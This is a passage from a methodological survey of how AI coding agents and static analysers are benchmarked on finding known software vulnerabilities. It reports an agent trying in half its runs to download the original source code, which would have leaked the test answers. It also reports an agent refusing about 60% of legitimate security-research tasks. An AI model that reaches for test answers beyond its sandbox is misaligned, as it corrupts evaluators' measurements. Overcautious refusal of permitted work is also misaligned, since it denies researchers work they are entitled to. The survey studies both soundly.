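|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepoAudit | 0 of 50 (0%) | 24 of 50 (48%) | 48 points | 48% |
| Codex | 34 of 50 (68%) | 45 of 50 (90%) | 22 points | 69% |
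| Claude Code | 40 of 50 (80%) | 48 of 50 (96%) | 16 points | 80% |
| CodeQL | 3 of 50 (6%) | 28 of 50 (56%) | 50 points | 53% |

The coding agents' leads over RepoAudit and CodeQL shrank by 38% to 46%. Codex's lead over RepoAudit fell from 68 percentage points to 42, and its lead over CodeQL fell from 62 to 34. Claude Code's lead over RepoAudit fell from 80 points to 48, and its lead over CodeQL fell from 74 to 40. Much of the agents' original advantage on leaks therefore seems to come from working out for themselves what a project's functions do.

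Part of the shrinkage was unavoidable, though, because Codex already found 68% of the leaks and could gain at most 32 points, while RepoAudit could gain up to 100. To adjust for this, the last column of the table shows how many of its earlier misses each tool recovered. By that measure, the list helped the agents more. Both readings are correct, so giving only one would mislead readers.

The tools also have limits that the list doesn't fix. With the same model and the same list of functions, Codex still found 21 more leaks than RepoAudit. Li and colleagues trace most of RepoAudit's remaining misses to its fixed prompt, which asks the model to describe paths through the code in a set format. The descriptions were often incomplete, or RepoAudit's next stage couldn't read them. CodeQL's standard queries mostly follow memory held by local variables, so they often miss leaks in which a program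 stores memory in a larger data structure and then fails to release it after an error.

Agents also make mistakes that have little to do with whether they know the functions. In the image-processing program ImageMagick, one function reserves memory at line 2770 and releases it at line 2831, but an early return at line 2785 skips the release. Claude Code judged the code safe because of the later release.

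The experiment covers only one weakness type, and each leak is worth two percentage points, so Claude Code's remaining lead over Codex comes from three cases. The results give recall but not precision, so they don't show whether the list also caused more false alarms. The experiment also used a complete list. A real team might forget some functions or never have written a list, and its tools would probably gain less.

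A second controlled test, *VULCONTEXTBENCH* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), measured the value of the surrounding code. It used 111 code changes that had each introduced a vulnerability, and asked GPT-5.5 whether each change introduced one and, if so, which. The model identified the flaw in 27.0% of samples when given only the change, and in 75.1% when also given the parts of the surrounding code that an annotator had marked as relevant. Neither version included the CVE description or the weakness type. A tester who trims a repository down to the "relevant" code, perhaps to save money, may therefore be giving away much of the answer.

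### Running every tool with and without the references

In the January study, KNighter wrote its rules from 18 example patches, taken from its original study, that the other tools didn't have. It found nothing, so the patches can't have inflated its score. But the study can't show how Codex would have done with the same patches. If KNighter had won, nobody could have told whether its method or the patches were responsible for the result.

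The function-list experiment shows how large this problem can be. The table below shows how Codex's lead over RepoAudit on the 50 leaks changes depending on which of the two has the list.

| | RepoAudit without the list | RepoAudit with the list |
|---|---|---|
| Codex without the list | 68 points | 20 points |
| Codex with the list | 90 points | 42 points |

The tools, model and leaks are the same throughout, but the lead ranges from 20 to 90 points. The two unequal cells mix the effect of the tool with the effect of the list. In the lower left cell, for example, Codex has the list and RepoAudit doesn't. There are two ways to divide the 90 points between them:

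- 90 = 68 (Codex instead of RepoAudit, neither with the list) + 22 (the list, for Codex)
- 90 = 48 (the list, for RepoAudit) + 42 (Codex instead of RepoAudit, both with the list)

The two divisions disagree because the list adds more percentage points to RepoAudit's recall than to Codex's. No single number can therefore stand for "the gain from the tool". A fair comparison runs every tool with and without the references and reports all the results. It then gives two kinds of difference separately:

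- Gain from the references = recall of a tool with them − recall of the same tool without them
- Gap between tools = recall of one tool − recall of another tool with the same references

Readers can then choose the comparison that fits their situation. A company that scans its own code can often list the functions that handle memory or files, so the results for tools given that list are the most relevant to it. For a researcher scanning an unfamiliar project, the results without the list are more relevant. Scores for tools given the advisory text are useful to someone who has an advisory and wants to find the flaw in the code, but they are a poor guide to how well a tool finds unknown flaws.

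The design only works if the testers separate what they supply from what a tool produces itself. For instance, IRIS's model labels a project's dangerous functions, so the tokens used to produce that list should count toward IRIS's total. If the testers wrote the list, it would be a reference, and they should give it to every tool that could use it. General instructions on how to look for flaws raise similar questions, which belong with the setup of the coding agents.

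Some tools can't easily take the references. Li and colleagues left KNighter, Semgrep and the Clang Static Analyzer out of the function-list experiment because their rules have particular functions and patterns built in. Extending one of KNighter's rules often means writing and debugging more than 100 lines of C code, whereas a coding agent can read a list in its prompt. For such tools, researchers should report the result without references and leave the cell for the result with references empty. If someone adapts a tool by hand, researchers should report the hours it took as part of the result.

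The researchers should also check whether any example patch fixes one of the test flaws, or a copy of that flaw elsewhere in the project. Such a patch would give the tool the answer to that case, so they should remove either the patch or the case.

### What a model may remember

Advisories, patches and discussions of well-known flaws are public, and language models train on large amounts of public text. As VulContextBench points out, a model that has memorized a CVE gets the same score as one that traced the data through the program. Even without having memorized the advisory, a model that has memorized the repaired version of a function may flag the vulnerable version because a line is missing.

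The recall figures in the January study may partly reflect memory, because all 265 flaws come from older public benchmarks. The C and C++ cases come from the projects with the most listed flaws of each type, and models have probably seen a lot of text about such projects. Of the study's 24 current projects and modules, 21 use code from after August 2025, the reported training cutoff of both GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the researchers used those projects to measure false alarms, so the results from them can't confirm the recall figures. Memory alone doesn't easily explain why Codex beat RepoAudit, since both used GPT-5.4. It could still have contributed, because Codex gives the model more freedom to pursue a suspected flaw than RepoAudit's fixed procedure does.

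The most common safeguard, which VulnGym uses, is to include only advisories published after the model's training cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. This safeguard weakens with newer models because their cutoffs are later. A model with a cutoff of June 2026 could have been trained on every advisory in VulnGym. Each new model therefore needs its own check, and scores on an old benchmark may rise simply because the training data now includes the answers.

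Even a correct date doesn't rule out every leak. The vulnerable code may be years older than the advisory, so the model may know the project well. A project may also publish the fix before the advisory, and a model can learn from the fix alone. The new flaw may also closely resemble an older one in the same project, though it's debatable whether this counts as a leak, since a human expert would use the same experience.

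Researchers can also keep the older cases and report results separately for those before and after the cutoff. Wang and colleagues did this for QLCoder, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4. It produced a successful query for 64 of 111 CVEs from before 2025 (57.7%) and 30 of 65 from 2025 (46.2%). They describe this as consistent performance, but the drop of 11.5 percentage points could also reflect memorisation, and with groups of this size it could easily be chance.

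The split is hard to interpret, partly because the periods overlap. Claude Sonnet 4's training data runs to March 2025, and the newer CVEs became public between January and August 2025, so its training data may include some of them.

The second problem is that the two groups contain different kinds of flaws. By a count of the CVEs that Wang and colleagues list, 104 of the 111 older ones but only 12 of the 65 newer ones belong to four types: path traversal, cross-site scripting, code injection and command injection. QLCoder succeeded on 59% of the CVEs of these four types and on 43% of the rest. Either the difference in types or memorisation could therefore explain the whole drop, because almost all the flaws of other types are also new. It would be useful to compare old and new flaws of the same type.

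Hou and colleagues also tested the tools on ten recent vulnerabilities, using the models' release date as the cutoff because it leaves a wider margin than the training cutoff. They turned off web search and again gave each tool the name of the vulnerable file.

If memory had produced the CyberGym scores, recall should have fallen on the recent vulnerabilities. It fell by 11 percentage points for Sorcar but rose by 17 to 21 points for the other three tools. This is reassuring about the ranking, and Hou and colleagues conclude that leaked data doesn't appear to explain their CyberGym results. The evidence is weak, though, because the recent cases may be easier, which would hide the effect of having no remembered answers. The recent set is also less varied than its size suggests, since four of its ten vulnerabilities are in two source files and three others are in Wireshark, a program for analysing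 network traffic.

Private code avoids the problem of public advisories. The Airbnb test in the previous section used flaws from internal tickets, which are unlikely to be in a model's training data. But because the code is private, outsiders can't rerun the test.

Researchers can also look for memorisation directly by reading what a model writes while it works. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, did this for tasks from CyberGym in which agents fill in a missing piece of a C or C++ project. In 64.0% of its reasoning traces (the text it produces before answering), GLM 5.3 stated that it recalled the original code. Such statements were rare in the models' ordinary messages.

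Such a statement doesn't prove that the memory is correct, and Sun and colleagues found its accuracy hard to judge because they couldn't tell which version of the code the model was recalling. The absence of a statement proves even less, since a model can use what it remembers without mentioning it. Familiarity with the project also didn't determine whether the code was secure. In one part of the experiment, where they changed only whether similar code elsewhere in the repository was secure, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code in 91% of runs when the similar code was secure and in 42% when it wasn't. Because the agents were writing code, the results can't show how much memory helps them find flaws.

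### What an agent may look up

An agent with internet access can look up an advisory it hasn't memorized. Wang and colleagues describe a run in which Claude Code, with web search switched on, was working on CVE-2025-27136, a flaw in the storage program LocalS3. The agent searched for the CVE number, and the first result was GitHub's advisory for the flaw. It then searched for ways to detect that type of flaw with CodeQL. This wasn't cheating, because QLCoder is allowed to see the CVE's details, but in a detection test the same search would reveal the answer. Wang and colleagues eventually switched web search off, partly because it was expensive and returned irrelevant material.

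An agent can also search for a project's code without knowing a CVE number. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to retrieve the original source code in 50.0% of its runs, while the other agents did so in at most 3.5%. Every attempt failed because the agents ran in isolated containers without network access. With access, an agent in a detection test could have downloaded the project's current version and compared it with the old one, and the differences would have included the fix.

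Because the models differ so much, an open network would have helped one agent far more than the others, and that agent's higher score would have looked like greater skill.

Researchers vary in how strictly they block internet access. Li and colleagues disabled all internet search for Codex and Claude Code in the January study. Hou and colleagues instruct the coding agents in the prompt not to use the internet. An instruction works only if the agent follows it, and an agent that can run commands may be able to download files without a search tool. Cutting off the network, as Sun and colleagues did, is safer, and a record of failed attempts then shows which agents would have used it. Blocking access doesn't remove what the model learned in training, so a test with no network still needs recent cases.

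The third place a tool can find the answer is the repository itself. Most projects use Git, which stores every past version of the code with a message about each change. If researchers download the full repository and switch to the vulnerable version, the later versions usually remain on the disk. An agent that runs Git commands could then read the fix and the message announcing it. Researchers can guard against this by copying the vulnerable files into a new folder without the history.

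VulnGym limits agents to eleven commands for listing, searching and reading files, and Git isn't one of them. This blocks the easiest way to read the Git history, although agents may still be able to open some of Git's files if the researchers leave them in place. The limit also prevents agents from running the program, so it affects how they can look for vulnerabilities as well as the risk of a leak.

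Clues can remain even without the history. For their ten recent vulnerabilities, Hou and colleagues removed existing inputs that triggered the flaw, helpful sample files and leftover development files. They also gave the test program a generic name, because its usual name could have revealed which component was vulnerable. It is hard to be sure such a clean-up is complete, since a comment or a half-finished test may also point to the flaw. Removing too much also makes the test less realistic. A developer scanning a project would normally have its sample files and history, so a tool that uses them well may do better in practice than in the cleaned test.

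## How should a commercial coding agent be set up as a baseline?

Researchers usually compare a new detector with Claude Code or Codex, because a security team could use one of those instead. This existing tool is the baseline, and a badly configured baseline makes almost any new tool look good. Besides controlling hints and leaked answers, researchers have to report exactly which configuration they tested, because Claude Code changes with updates, runs on many different models and follows whatever instructions the user types.

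### Settings to fix and publish

Eight settings can change the result enough that a study should hold them constant and report them.

| Setting | What to publish | How it can change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Product version | The exact number, such as Claude Code 2.1.251 | Updates can change the built-in instructions and tools |
| Model snapshot | The dated model, such as gpt-5.5-2026-04-23 | The same product can run on a weak or a strong model |
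| Reasoning effort | The level, such as medium | More effort lets the model work longer before it answers |
| Prompt | The full text | It tells the agent what to look for and how to check it |
| Tools | All tools and add-ons | An agent that can't run the program can't test a suspicion |
| Permissions | Allowed commands, folders and network access | A blocked command can stop an investigation, and an open network can reveal the answer |
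| Limits | Minutes, turns, tokens or dollars | The search may end before it reaches the flaw |
| Attempts | The number of runs and how they count | More tries produce more finds |

A coding agent's recall can depend heavily on the model it runs. Before their main test, Hou and colleagues ran a pilot on ten CyberGym projects, each with one known vulnerability. Claude Code found one of the ten with Claude Haiku 4.5, seven with Sonnet 4.6 and eight with Opus 4.7. Because recall ranged from 10% to 80% with the same product, a paper needs to name the model as well.

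Reasoning effort seems to matter less, at least in the one comparison that isolates it. *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (Tal, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine configurations of security tools on 108 vulnerabilities in 20 web applications. Claude Code with Opus 5 found 85 of the vulnerabilities at "xhigh" effort and 81 at medium. Each figure comes from a single run, and the runs were about a month apart, so the difference could be chance.

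Limits are easy to set too low. DeepSec, an AI scanner in the same study, first ran with at most 30 turns (steps of the agent's loop) per batch of files. After one run failed at the limit, Tal and colleagues started again with 150 turns, the product's default. Claude Code kept a limit of 30. Its logs don't record why each run ended, so it's impossible to tell whether the limit stopped any of them early.

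The number of attempts matters because agents' results vary between runs. If an agent finds a certain flaw in half of its runs, the chance that at least one of three runs finds it is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. Specialised detectors often have retries built in. Revelio makes up to five attempts to trigger each candidate vulnerability, and limiting it to one attempt reduced its recall in the ten-project pilot from 90% to 60%. A comparison between such a detector and an agent should give both the same total budget, whether measured in time, tokens or money.

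Researchers also need to check that the baseline is working. DeepSec with the model GPT-5.6 Sol reported no findings for 16 of the 20 applications, although every run ended without an error. Its median run took four turns, compared with 116 when DeepSec used Opus 5. Tal and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model or a faulty connection was responsible, and drew no conclusion about the model. Researchers would catch many such failures by running each setup on a few easy flaws before the test and looking into any run that ends unusually early.

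### Separating the model from the harness

A coding agent's score depends on both its model and its harness. If a new detector and its baseline use different models, the comparison can't show whether a difference in their scores comes from the model or the harness.

The January study by Li and colleagues varied both the model and the harness for RepoAudit. With its original model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, RepoAudit found none of the 110 C and C++ vulnerabilities. With the much newer GPT-5.4, it found two. Replacing RepoAudit's harness with Codex while keeping GPT-5.4 added another 64, partly because RepoAudit's built-in list of memory functions is short.

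Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Vulnerability Detection*, ran all their tests on one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The task was to decide whether a given C or C++ function contained a particular type of weakness. On its own, the model saw only the function, while Codex and Claude Code could also search the repository. The table shows recall, with precision in brackets, averaged over three runs.

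| Setup | Buffer overflow | Use after free | Null pointer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 58.1% (67.1%) | 22.0% (61.4%) | 68.0% (55.6%) |
| Codex | 53.8% (67.5%) | 31.8% (86.0%) | 71.3% (62.6%) |
| Claude Code | 56.5% (71.7%) | 43.5% (84.3%) | 67.9% (61.0%) |

The harness barely affected recall for buffer overflows and null-pointer bugs. For use-after-free bugs, Claude Code found twice as many vulnerable functions as the model alone, with better precision. This is probably because the memory is often freed in another function, which only the agents could look up. The value of a harness can therefore depend on the type of flaw, which an average over all types would hide.

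Zhao and colleagues also tested their own detector, LeanGuard, in all three setups. In LeanGuard, the model corrects a list of facts about the code, such as where a pointer is checked, and the proof checker Lean then tests whether every dangerous operation has a matching safeguard. LeanGuard had higher average recall than the corresponding baseline in all nine comparisons. With Claude Code on use-after-free flaws, for example, recall rose from 43.5% to 54.9%, while precision fell from 84.3% to 77.6%. LeanGuard and the baseline used the same model in each comparison, so the gains can't come from a stronger model. However, people have to write LeanGuard's specification for each weakness type by hand.

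The best harness can also depend on the model. Ji and colleagues tested all nine combinations of three models and three harnesses on VulnGym's 31 hardest advisories. The table shows how many advisories each combination located.

| Harness | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GLM-5.2 | MiniMax-M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 7 (22.58%) | 2 (6.45%) | 5 (16.13%) |
| Claude Code | 3 (9.68%) | 4 (12.90%) | 4 (12.90%) |
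| MiniSWE | 5 (16.13%) | 5 (16.13%) | 5 (16.13%) |

With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, OpenHands did better than Claude Code, but with GLM-5.2 it did worse. Testing only one of these models would have made one harness look clearly better. The difference with GLM-5.2 was only two advisories, however, so the reversal is weak evidence about these particular products. It may also have more to do with formatting than with security skill. Ji and colleagues count 39 cases in which an agent returned no usable finding, and 18 of them came from OpenHands with GLM-5.2.

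None of these nine combinations pairs Claude Code with a Claude model, and Zhao and colleagues likewise ran both commercial agents on DeepSeek's model. Using one model throughout is a sound way to compare harnesses, but the scores are weak evidence of how well the product that customers buy performs, because a vendor presumably develops its agent mainly for its own models.

A harness can also set an upper limit on what any model could find. DeepSec selects files for the model without using a model to choose them. For 52 of the 108 vulnerabilities in the study by Tal and colleagues, it selected none of the files involved, and neither of the two models they tried found any of them. In one application, it selected only the Dockerfile, which contains build instructions.

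A new detector needs at least two comparisons with each coding agent. One runs the agent on the detector's own model, to isolate the effect of the harness. The other runs it on the best model the agent's vendor offers, because a customer would choose that one. In their pilot, Hou and colleagues compared Revelio with Claude Code in both ways. With Sonnet 4.6 for every step, Revelio found eight of the ten known vulnerabilities and Claude Code found seven. With each tool's preferred models, Revelio found nine and Claude Code eight. Revelio's lead was larger when other flaws were counted. With Sonnet 4.6, it confirmed 14 vulnerabilities in total, twice as many as Claude Code.

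### Instructions and enforcement

Users can change an agent's behaviour considerably without changing its model or software. Many do this with skills, which are files of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. In *How Effectively Do Security Skills Guide Coding Agents in Vulnerability Detection*, Xue, Akbarpour and colleagues (2026) collected 12,402 skills from three public marketplaces and selected 37 that follow different procedures for finding flaws. They ran each skill in Claude Code with four models on 100 Linux kernel vulnerabilities, for a total of 14,800 runs. They told the agent which files to inspect. A fully correct answer had to identify the correct weakness type, function and statement.

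Only 11.1% of the runs were fully correct. The rate ranged from 3% to 15.75% across skills, and from 5.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 20.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro across models. In this test, the choice of skill mattered almost as much as the choice of model. The better skills mostly told the agent to collect a broad set of suspicious places and then verify each one, while the weaker ones more often began with a narrow list of patterns to search for.

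Xue and colleagues don't report any runs without a skill, so their results can't show whether even the best skill beats a plain request to find vulnerabilities. A poor skill could make an agent worse. Some of the skills they tested depended on files or tools that weren't available, and in one such run the agent abandoned the skill's checklist and did a generic review instead. A baseline that uses a skill should therefore also include runs without it.

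Better instructions can help a lot. Xue and colleagues had a model repeatedly revise five of the best skills based on the vulnerabilities they had missed. On 100 new kernel vulnerabilities, the share of fully correct answers rose from 6.05% to 11.20%. It rose from 8.6% to 18.4% with Claude Sonnet 5, but only from 3.4% to 4.4% with Haiku 4.5. A prompt that works well with one model may do little for another, so researchers should tune the prompt on the model they plan to test.

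Revised skills of this kind are close to reference information because they contain lessons from 100 flaws in the project used in the test. The other tools should therefore have access to those flaws too. General advice, such as "check every error path", contains no information about a particular project and counts as part of the prompt.

Software can enforce steps that an agent might skip if it were only instructed to follow them. Hou and colleagues measured the difference by testing four versions of a detector, all running Sonnet 4.6, on the ten pilot projects. The first version's prompt only asked it to find all memory-safety bugs and trigger them. The second version's prompt also described Revelio's two stages. The third used two prompts, one for an agent that wrote a ranked list of candidates and one for an agent that tried to confirm them. The fourth was Revelio itself, which enforces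 the stages in software.

| Version | Known vulnerabilities found (of 10) | All confirmed vulnerabilities | False discovery rate | Cost per confirmed vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prompt | 6 | 6 | 33% | $16.74 |
| Two stages described | 6 | 7 | 22% | $14.67 |
| Two separate prompts | 6 | 11 | 31% | $10.57 |
| Two stages enforced | 8 | 14 | 0% | $8.43 |

Hou and colleagues conclude that prompting alone can't reproduce Revelio's gains. The table partly supports this. Better prompts raised the number of confirmed vulnerabilities from 6 to 11, and enforcement added three more. Recall of known vulnerabilities rose only with enforcement, by just two cases. The false discovery rate of zero again follows from Revelio's design.

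The first three versions also ran on a simple agent that Hou and colleagues built for Revelio rather than a commercial product. With the same model and a prompt similar to the second version's, Claude Code found seven known vulnerabilities in the same ten projects. The experiment is therefore good evidence for adding enforcement to Revelio's own agent, but weaker evidence that a well-prompted commercial agent would fall equally far behind.

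### What the vendor's security review leaves out

Some vendors supply a ready-made security mode, which looks like the obvious baseline. In Claude Code, the user types /security-review, and the agent follows instructions that Anthropic wrote. Those instructions also tell it what not to report. According to Tal and colleagues, who examined version 2.1.251, the built-in prompt treats three weakness types differently from the rest:

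- It excludes regular-expression denial of service, in which a specially written text takes a program so long to check against a pattern that the service stalls.
- It asks for prototype pollution, in which an attacker alters properties that many JavaScript objects share, only at extremely high confidence.
- It sets the same condition for open redirects, in which a link on a trusted site forwards visitors to an address the attacker chose.

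A company may have good reasons for such a policy, since developers stop reading a tool's reports if too many seem unimportant. But a benchmark that includes these weaknesses tests the policy as well as the agent's ability. Such weaknesses make up 20 of the 108 vulnerabilities in the study by Tal and colleagues, who all work for Snyk, a security company. Its static analyser, Snyk Code, was one of the tools compared.

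However, they ran a control that was unfavorable to their own product. They kept Claude Code, the model Opus 5 and the effort level the same but replaced /security-review with a general audit prompt. The control completed on 19 of the 20 applications, and those 19 contain 105 of the vulnerabilities.

| Setup | Excluded or restricted types (of 20) | All other types (of 85) | Total (of 105) |
|---|---|---|---|
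| Claude Code, /security-review | 9 | 74 | 83 |
| Claude Code, general audit prompt | 16 | 77 | 93 |
| Snyk Code | 18 | 69 | 87 |

With the built-in review, Claude Code finished slightly behind Snyk Code, and with the general prompt it finished ahead. Seven of the ten additional finds with the general prompt were of the three types that the built-in review's policy excludes or restricts. Precision was 73.2% with the general prompt and 74.8% with the built-in review, so the policy improved precision little in this test. These results come from one run of each setup, about a month apart, and the vendor may have changed the model's service in between.

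Before a test, researchers should read the agent's built-in instructions, where they can, and compare them with the weakness types on their list. They can then report recall separately for the types the vendor excludes. Dropping those types would favour the agent over tools that report them. If researchers gave only a combined score, the agent would seem unable to find weaknesses that the vendor had chosen to exclude.

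A paper should name the agent's security mode along with its version, because vendors may offer more than one mode. OpenAI's Codex Security has a standard and a deep mode. Tal and colleagues used only the standard one, so their results don't show what the deep mode could find.

### When the agent refuses

Vendors train or configure their models to refuse some security requests, because finding a flaw to fix it involves much of the same work as finding one to exploit it. When Hou and colleagues used Claude Code on Opus 4.7, it refused about 60% of the time. They had already applied to Anthropic's programme for security researchers, which can relax the safeguards. For the tasks that failed, they used the older Opus 4.6, which is in the same tier and costs the same per token.

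The 53% recall they report for Claude Code therefore describes a mixture of two models. Substitution is one of four ways to handle a refused task:

| Treatment | What the score then describes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as a miss | The product as an ordinary user meets it | Mixes the vendor's policy with the model's ability |
| Drop the task for every tool | Ability on the tasks the agent accepted | The accepted tasks may be easier or harder than the rest |
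| Retry a fixed number of times | The product in the hands of a patient user | Gives the agent extra attempts |
| Use another model | A combination of two models | The score belongs to neither model |

Counting refusals as misses can change a ranking. If Opus 4.7 refused 60 of the 100 tasks, this rule would have limited Claude Code to 40% recall, even if it had found the flaw in every task it accepted. Codex scored 39%, so Claude Code's clear lead would have shrunk to one point at best and probably become a deficit. Revelio would have come first either way, but by a much wider margin if refusals counted as misses.

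No single way of scoring refusals answers every question, so a study should publish the number of refusals and at least two scores, one that counts refusals as misses and one that compares all tools on only the tasks the agent accepted. If the researchers use a substitute model, they should also give its results separately. They should report the date of the runs too, because Hou and colleagues found that the safeguards changed quickly during their tests.

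The kind of proof a study requires may also affect how often an agent refuses. Hou and colleagues point out that a model may struggle to distinguish a request for an input that triggers a flaw from a request for an exploit. An agent might refuse to write the input but agree to describe the flaw. The same agent could score much higher in a study like January's, where pointing to the vulnerable place was enough.

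### A strong baseline

A strong baseline has two configurations. The first is the vendor's security mode with default settings, which shows what a team gets without any effort. The second is the same product and model with a general prompt that the researchers tuned for the task. The first isn't enough on its own. In Tal and colleagues' results, it would have understated the number of vulnerabilities Claude Code can find by ten.

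Tuning means trying several prompts and settings on practice cases and keeping the best. The practice cases have to be separate from the test cases, or the chosen settings may just fit the test. Hou and colleagues selected each tool's models in a pilot on ten projects, all of which are also among the 100 in the main test. This overlap probably had little effect on the comparison. If every tool got the same results on those ten projects in the pilot and the main test, then on the other 90 Revelio found 60 known vulnerabilities (67%) and Claude Code found 45 (50%). The gap is 17 percentage points, compared with 16 on the full set.

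The skills study shows how misleading scores on the selection cases can be. The four best skills in the first test were fully correct in 15% to 16% of runs, but in only 5% to 7% on the 100 new vulnerabilities, with the same models and no changes to the skills. Selection can't explain all of that drop. The average skill scored 11% on the first set, so the new vulnerabilities must also have been harder. But a paper that compared a tuned tool's score on its own practice cases with a baseline's score on new ones would report a large and meaningless lead.

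The agent should also get as much tuning as the new tool, which is easy to neglect because researchers spend most of their time on their own system. For Revelio, Hou and colleagues compared three assignments of models to stages, three limits on the number of candidates and three limits on retries. They compared three models for each coding agent but gave every agent the same prompt, and they acknowledge that other prompts could change the agents' results. A fairer plan would be to set a budget for each tool in advance, say 20 practice flaws, $500 and three working days, and freeze every setting when the budget runs out.

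That budget should cover simple software around the agent as well as the prompt. In the June comparison, 52 of Claude Code's 107 claims failed the researchers' rerun. A short script that reran each input and deleted the failures would have cut Claude Code's false discovery rate from 49% to zero and left its recall at 53%. Revelio's remaining advantage over that baseline would have been the additional vulnerabilities it found.

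## When does a report count as finding the known vulnerability?

A tool's report usually names a weakness type and one or more lines of code, and often explains the problem. To calculate recall, researchers use a matching rule to decide whether the report describes a flaw on their list. Changing the rule can more than double a tool's recall, even though its reports stay the same.

Suppose a photo-album website has a path traversal flaw. Line 30 of routes.py takes a photo's name from a visitor's request and passes it to the function load_photo, which begins at line 50 of storage.py. Line 56 opens the photo without checking the name for "../", so a visitor can read files outside the photo folder. The fix adds the missing check.

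A tool reports path traversal at line 50 of storage.py and gives line 30 of routes.py as the entry point. It correctly explains that load_photo accepts names containing "../" and supplies a request that fetches a password file. The table applies seven common rules to this report.

| Matching rule | Comparison with the listed flaw | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Right weakness type anywhere in the repository | Both are path traversal | Pass |
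| Right file | Both are in storage.py | Pass |
| Right function | Both are in load_photo | Pass |
| Right line, within two or five lines | Line 50 is six lines from line 56 | Fail |
| Right entry point and dangerous operation, each within five lines | The entry point matches, but the operation is six lines off | Fail |
| Same mechanism | Both involve a missing check for "../" | Pass |
| Input that fails on the vulnerable build only | The request fetches the password file before the fix but not after it | Pass |

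The report describes the flaw correctly and proves it, but fails two rules because it points to the start of the function. Another report might give lines 30 and 56 but wrongly blame symbolic links, which are files that redirect to other files. That report would pass every location rule but fail on the mechanism. The seven rules therefore don't form a simple scale from lenient to strict.

### Weakness type, file and function

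A rule based only on weakness type is easy to apply, but it accepts reports about the wrong part of the code. If the album's upload page also had a path traversal flaw, a report about that page would count as finding the flaw in load_photo. The rule can also reject a correct report that uses an unusual name for the weakness, so researchers need a list of acceptable alternative names.

A report that meets the file rule at least shows a developer where to start. In VLoc Bench, Priyanshu and colleagues calculate an F1 score from the files a tool names. If a fix changed three files and a tool named five, two of them correct, its precision would be 40%, its recall 67% and its F1 50%. The best of the 27 models averaged an F1 of 22.9%. Even when a tool names the right file, the developer may still have thousands of lines to read.

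Under the function rule, it doesn't matter whether a report points to the first line of load_photo or to the line that opens the file. But many flaws involve several functions. In the earlier null-pointer example, a helper returned the null pointer and its caller used it, so researchers would have to decide whether naming either function alone was enough.

### How close the line has to be

The best evidence on line tolerance comes from Snyk VulnBench 2.0 (Tal and colleagues, October 2026), the test of 108 web-application vulnerabilities from the previous section. Snyk sells one of the tools tested, Snyk Code.

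To count, a report had to give the right weakness type. For 90 of the vulnerabilities, it also had to give both the entry point and the dangerous operation, each to within two lines. One location was enough for the other 18, which had shorter recorded paths. The two-line margin allows for statements that run over several lines. Tal and colleagues also rescored the same reports with other margins.

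| Tool and model | Exact line | Within 2 lines | Within 10 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snyk Code | 85 | 89 | 89 |
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | 79 | 85 | 85–88 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 5 | 55 | 73 | 73–76 |
| Codex Security, GPT-5.6 Luna | 15 | 45 | 61 |
| Codex Security, GPT-5.6 Terra | 6 | 35 | 63 |
| Codex Security, GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 | 34 | 71 |

Widening the margin from two lines to ten barely changed the results for Snyk Code and Claude Code, but it more than doubled the score of Codex Security with Sol. Among the Codex Security models, Luna ranked first and Sol last at two lines, and the order reversed at ten. When any line in the right file counted, Sol reached 80.

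Codex Security tended to mark a place just above the dangerous line. With Sol, it missed 57 dangerous operations despite reporting some location in the right file. In 53 of these cases, it had labelled the nearest location as the dangerous operation. Sixteen of the 57 nearest locations were the flaw's entry point, which normally comes earlier in the code. Of the other 41, 39 lay above the dangerous line, and the median distance was six lines. In one application, a function that exports articles as PDFs runs an unsafe command on line 16, but Codex Security reported line 10, where the function begins.

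Tal and colleagues argue that a developer needs line-level evidence to act on a report. That is reasonable for a long function, but a developer who starts reading at line 10 will reach line 16 within seconds. In such cases, a two-line limit measures how a tool labels code more than whether it found the flaw. A ten-line limit risks reaching into a neighbouring function with a different problem.

Snyk's choices could also have favoured its own product, Snyk Code, because the researchers used its location format and names for weakness types. Snyk Code came first under their main rule. However, Snyk Code and Claude Code with Opus 5 remained the top two under all 20 alternative rules. Snyk Code led under 18, and Claude Code with Opus 5 led under the two that accepted any line in the right file. Lower positions were less stable. Under seven rules, Codex Security with Sol replaced Claude Code with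 Sonnet 5 in the top four.

VulnGym allows a wider margin of five lines but always requires both ends of the path. If the invented report had named line 51, it would have passed VulnGym's rule but failed Snyk's. When an advisory has several recorded paths, an agent needs to find only one to get credit for the advisory.

Ji and colleagues broke down 347 failures on VulnGym's hardest cases:

| What the agent got right | Failures |
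|---|---|
| Neither file | 93 |
| At least one file, but neither line | 103 |
| The critical operation only | 80 |
| The entry point only | 32 |
| No usable finding | 39 |

In 112 of the failures (32%), the agent correctly located either the entry point or the critical operation, so these would have counted as finds under a rule that required only one of them. Agents missed the entry point more often than the critical operation. Missing the entry point matters less to a developer who only has to repair the unsafe line than to one who must work out whether an attacker can reach it.

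Two tools can also score about the same when judged by file but differently when judged by line. In another VulnGym task, agents receive the entry point and look for the critical operation. MiniSWE with DeepSeek-V4-Flash named the right file for 51% of the targets and the right line for 16%. Claude Code with GLM-5.2 named the right file for 49% and the right line for 30%.

### The same mechanism

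Two reports can name the same line but describe different problems. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. It tested eight models on 265 code changes with known vulnerabilities, from nine projects including Firefox and OpenSSL. A report counted only if it explained what triggers the flaw, which operation becomes unsafe and which safety condition the code violates.

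In 68% of the misses, the agent reported a different problem in a file that contained the flaw. One change to curl, a program for transferring data, left a pointer to memory that the program later released. All eight models reported a problem in the right file, but four reported that the program had failed to release the memory, nearly the opposite of the real flaw, and the GPT models described a logic error.

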